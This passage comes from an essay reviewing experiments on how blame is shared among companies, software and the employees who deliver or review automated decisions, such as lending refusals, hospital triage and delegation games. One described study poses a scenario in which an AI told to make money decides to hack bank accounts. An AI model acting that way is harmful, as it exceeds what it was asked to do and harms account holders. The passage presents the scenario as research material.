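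In the study, people who had lost tended to rate an AI as fairer than a manager, and higher fairness ratings went with greater acceptance. The statistical analysis estimates this indirect effect but doesn't prove that the fairness rating caused the acceptance, because the same people answered both questions in one sitting and may have wanted to be consistent.

One result from Garvey and colleagues comes closer to measuring escalation. When a humanlike bot offered an unexpectedly high price, 83 per cent of participants wanted to deal with a different agent, according to the newsletter Science Says. This shows that many people who dislike an offer would seek another route if they had one. The newsletter does not give the matching figure for a plain bot, so it is unclear how much of the 83 per cent was due to the bot's humanlike appearance and how much to the price.

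Even a small effect on appeals could matter. Appeals at least partly reversed about 93 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If a new way of announcing denials reduced appeals by a tenth, about nine fewer patients per 1,000 denials would get a reversal, assuming the appeals not filed were as likely to succeed as the rest. The insurer's satisfaction scores might rise at the same time.

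A better experiment would vary who decides separately from who delivers the news, and give participants a real way to appeal. The researchers could also deliberately refuse some applications that met the stated criteria and count how many of those applicants appealed. If having an employee deliver the news raised satisfaction but reduced appeals among them, the employee would be harming them by what Goffman called "cooling out", consoling people so that they accept a loss. An employee who helped them recognise the mistake and appeal would improve their recourse, even without the power to override the decision.

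Such an experiment would need far more people than most of those above. Suppose 11.5 per cent of refused customers normally appeal and a different messenger reduces this to 9.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,700 refused customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. Choi and Chao's experiment divided 638 people among six groups. Researchers can detect a difference in average ratings with far fewer participants, which may be one reason they so often rely on ratings.

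Large companies issue enough refusals to run the test on real customers. A lender could randomly choose whether an employee or an automatic message delivers the software's decision, give both groups the same reasons and the same way to appeal, and compare how many refusals it later reverses. But if one method saves money because more customers give up instead of appealing, the lender has little reason to publish the result unless a regulator asks for it.

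## Who gets blamed when a person fronts a machine's decision

When an employee delivers an unfair decision made by software, the customer might blame the employee, the software, the company or nobody. In Davies's accountability sink the blame disappears, and in Elish's moral crumple zone it falls on the employee. Researchers can test these predictions by describing a bad outcome and letting people rate or punish everyone involved.

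### Passing an unfair choice to somebody else

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or keep nine, give B nine and give the two receivers one each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One receiver, drawn at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

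When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice and B chose the unfair split, receivers took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Yet A gained the same amount from the unfair split either way, and could have guaranteed a fair one.

Many players seem to have expected this. Among A players, 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable option for A, because B often chose the unfair split and took most of the punishment for it. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish A more, and A players delegated more often in the later rounds.

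B could have chosen the fair split, but someone who fronts a machine's decision has no such choice. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* describes an experiment in which the intermediary had only unfair options. Recipients still punished the first player less for delegating than for choosing directly, and punished the intermediary more. The intermediary's extra punishment disappeared when they could only start a random draw between the unfair options. Having some choice may therefore be enough to attract blame, even if none of the options would help the person affected.

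### A delegate that cannot be punished

Bartling and Fischbacher also let some A players delegate the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. B then had no part in the decision but still received nine points if the split was unfair.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
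| A chose it, but could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A chose it, but could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

When A delegated the decision to a person, punishment shifted to that person but the total did not fall. The total fell by about a quarter when A delegated to the die instead, and A still received most of the remaining punishment. If software worked like the die, a company that used it would escape some of the blame but keep most of it.

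A company has more control over its software than A had over the die, which should leave it with more of the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that shows why. Let p be the chance of an unfair outcome before anyone acts, and β the chance that a human delegate will choose it. If delegating raises the chance from p to β, and the delegate's choice raises it to 1, their shares of responsibility are

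A: (β − p) / (1 − p)  B: (1 − β) / (1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.4, A has 14 per cent of the responsibility and B has 86 per cent. But if a lender's software refuses everyone with a score below 600, β is 1 for an applicant with 580, so the whole share belongs to the lender that adopted the rule.

The measure also gives A full responsibility for the die's choice, because chance can't be responsible for anything. Receivers were more lenient, taking only 64 per cent as much from A as when A had chosen the unfair split directly. They knew exactly what A had done, whereas a refused applicant may not know that the lender set a threshold.

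### A spokesperson with no say

*Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018) comes closest to testing who gets blamed when someone fronts a machine's decision, although in this experiment a person made the decision. Garofalo and Rott adapted the Zurich game for 868 participants at two Spanish universities. A decision maker divided €20, and either she or a spokesperson with no say in the division told the receivers the result. A receiver could pay €1 to take up to €3.50 each from the decision maker and the spokesperson.

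When receivers could punish the decision maker and the spokesperson separately, an unfair split cost the decision maker €1.58 on average and the spokesperson €1.14. The spokesperson lost almost three-quarters as much despite having decided nothing.

Receivers don't seem to have punished spokespersons for speaking. Once the researchers accounted for the wording of the message, who delivered it made no detectable difference, and receivers also punished spokespersons who had stayed silent. A more likely reason is that the unfair split gave the spokesperson €9. The fee for punishing was also fixed, so a receiver who had paid to punish the decision maker could punish the spokesperson at no extra cost. A bank clerk on a fixed salary gains nothing from a refusal, so customers may have less reason to punish the clerk than receivers had to punish the spokesperson.

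The wording of the announcement mattered more. Whoever announced an unfair split had to choose between a message that expressed regret and one that explained the split as a matter of need. Receivers punished after 70 per cent of the regretful messages and 44 per cent of the others. This difference almost disappeared when the rules made any punishment fall equally on the decision maker and the spokesperson. Garofalo and Rott infer that receivers saw regret as an attempt to shift blame, but this is tentative because the difference was not statistically significant when they analysed decision makers and spokespersons separately.

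If they are right, a clerk who says "I'm so sorry, it's the system" could annoy a customer who hears it as an excuse. The South Korean driver who apologised "like I'm the one who's late" accepted the fault instead of passing it on. The experiment did not test that kind of apology.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants read about mistakes in bank lending, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. An employee had worked on the loans with either another person or an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which of the two had caused the mistake.

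In four experiments with 1,801 participants, people held an employee more responsible when the employee's partner was an AI rather than a human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, the employee's average score for a harmful lending mistake was 66 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. The gap was almost as large for a minor filing error. It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

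Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for the difference. They did not preregister the experiments, so they had not committed to an analysis before they saw the data. The employee in their stories also helped make the decision, so the results apply more directly to people like Cigna's medical directors than to a banker who relays a refusal. If people assign blame according to autonomy, they should blame the banker less once they realise that the banker has no autonomy in the decision.

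Freedom to choose also affected blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In some of its scenarios, a person tells an AI to make money, or an AI tells a person to, and the one instructed decides to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the one who gave the instruction, whether the hacker was the person or the AI. A ride-pooling driver who takes a shortcut to make up for the software's delays might therefore be blamed more if something goes wrong than one who stays on the route.

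### A nurse, the IT staff and the board

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's control:

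- In the loop, the system needed human authorisation for each decision.
- On the loop, a human stepped in only when necessary.
- Out of the loop, people gave up control once the system was running.

Participants barely distinguished between the first two arrangements, although lawyers and regulators often do. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed considerably in the third, where humans were out of the loop, and the nurse's differed most. Presumably they blamed the nurse less when the nurse could no longer intervene. Ratings of the AI system stayed about the same in all three arrangements.

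A company that makes an employee the supervisor of its software may therefore expose that person to about as much blame as if they had approved every decision. A supervisor with 400 cases a day might have little chance to intervene, but the experiment did not vary workload, so it can't show whether people would blame that supervisor less.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the system's design. One version met two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system had to respond to the considerations the relevant people would find decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects.

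Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system failed these conditions, but they did not blame the nurse detectably less. The study concludes that design failures move blame up the hierarchy but don't make closeness to the harm seem less important. The shift was fairly small. Design accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

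Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less. An inquiry into a real accident could likewise expose bad management without clearing the operator. Elish describes something similar after Three Mile Island. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still said in its report that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

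### When the company takes the blame

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) compared people's opinions of a company after an error by an algorithm and after one by a person. In one study, an investment firm's mistake had cost its customers money. The firm's average rating was 4.55 when an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 when a manager had. The ratings did not differ significantly when there was no mistake, so people were reacting to the error and not just to the use of an algorithm.

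The difference also affected how much people donated. Participants could give part of their $1.50 payment to charity through a company whose advertisement had called the coronavirus a "Chinese virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

In a study about faulty cruise control in cars, participants thought an algorithm was less able than employees to form intentions and act on them, and held it less responsible. But they still rated the algorithm's responsibility at 4.53 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for employees.

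Four features removed or reversed the company's advantage. Higher scores in the table mean a better opinion of the company.

| Feature | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name, "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Learning from data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A subjective task, such as judging an applicant's personality | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Interaction with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

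Many customer-service assistants now learn from data and hold conversations, and some have human names. A company that uses one may therefore get little of the leniency that participants showed towards a plain algorithm in 2021.

The results also suggest that a company may not protect itself by letting an employee take the blame. In the Zurich game, A and B were separate players, so blaming B helped A. But customers thought less of a company when its own staff had made the mistake, so they seem to treat an employee as part of the company. Calling an error "human" may protect the technology's reputation, as in Elish's account of moral crumple zones, but damage the company's.

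Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should say after an error. When an algorithm had caused the cruise-control fault, participants rated the carmaker 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers and 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision. In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for marketers, they advise companies not to publicise human supervision after such an error, although they say it may help to fix the algorithm. A company that follows this advice could add human reviewers without telling customers, who would then not know whom to ask for help.

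### The sink and the crumple zone compared

The evidence for the crumple zone is strongest when an employee takes part in the decision or could intervene. This was true of both the nurse and the employee with an AI partner. Adding a nominal reviewer may therefore create someone to blame, as Green warns in his criticism of human oversight.

The evidence is weaker for an employee who only announces the result, because none of these experiments includes someone who relays a machine's decision and visibly can't override it. The spokesperson in Garofalo and Rott's experiment had no power and still lost money, but also profited from the unfair split. The other results suggest that people would blame a salaried clerk less than a nurse who could have intervened. That depends on people knowing that the clerk is powerless, and customers often assume that a person made the decision.

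To test this, researchers could tell some participants that a bank employee can override the software and others that the employee can't, then ask everyone how much they blame the employee, the manager and the bank. They could also vary whether the employee earns a bonus for refusals. If participants still substantially blamed an employee who had no override and no bonus, the crumple zone would extend to people who only deliver decisions.

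Some of the blame disappeared when a die made the choice, and companies suffered less after a plain algorithm's error. These findings give some support to the idea of an accountability sink. But whoever chose to use the die or the algorithm still got much of the blame. The company should get more of the blame when customers can see that it set the rule, or when its software seems human.

These experiments can't fully test a sink, because they always gave participants a way to express blame. A receiver who wanted to punish A only had to give up a point. A refused borrower may blame the bank's executives just as much but have no way to reach them, and so shout at the clerk. The clerk would then be a small-scale crumple zone for the borrower's anger, while the complaint went into a sink. This is close to what happened to Centrelink staff under Robodebt.

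### Legal liability and discipline

Participants' opinions of a fictional nurse don't determine who pays damages or loses a job. The tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt didn't need to consider whether customers would blame the chatbot. Employers also discipline staff for their own reasons, such as missing targets, as STAT reported at naviHealth. Customers' blame can still affect a worker if the employer collects it, as Shucle does through passenger ratings.

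Prosecutors can also single out the person nearest the machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car. When Elish published her article in 2019, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Unlike a clerk who delivers a refusal, the driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, so prosecutors could at least point to something she had failed to do.
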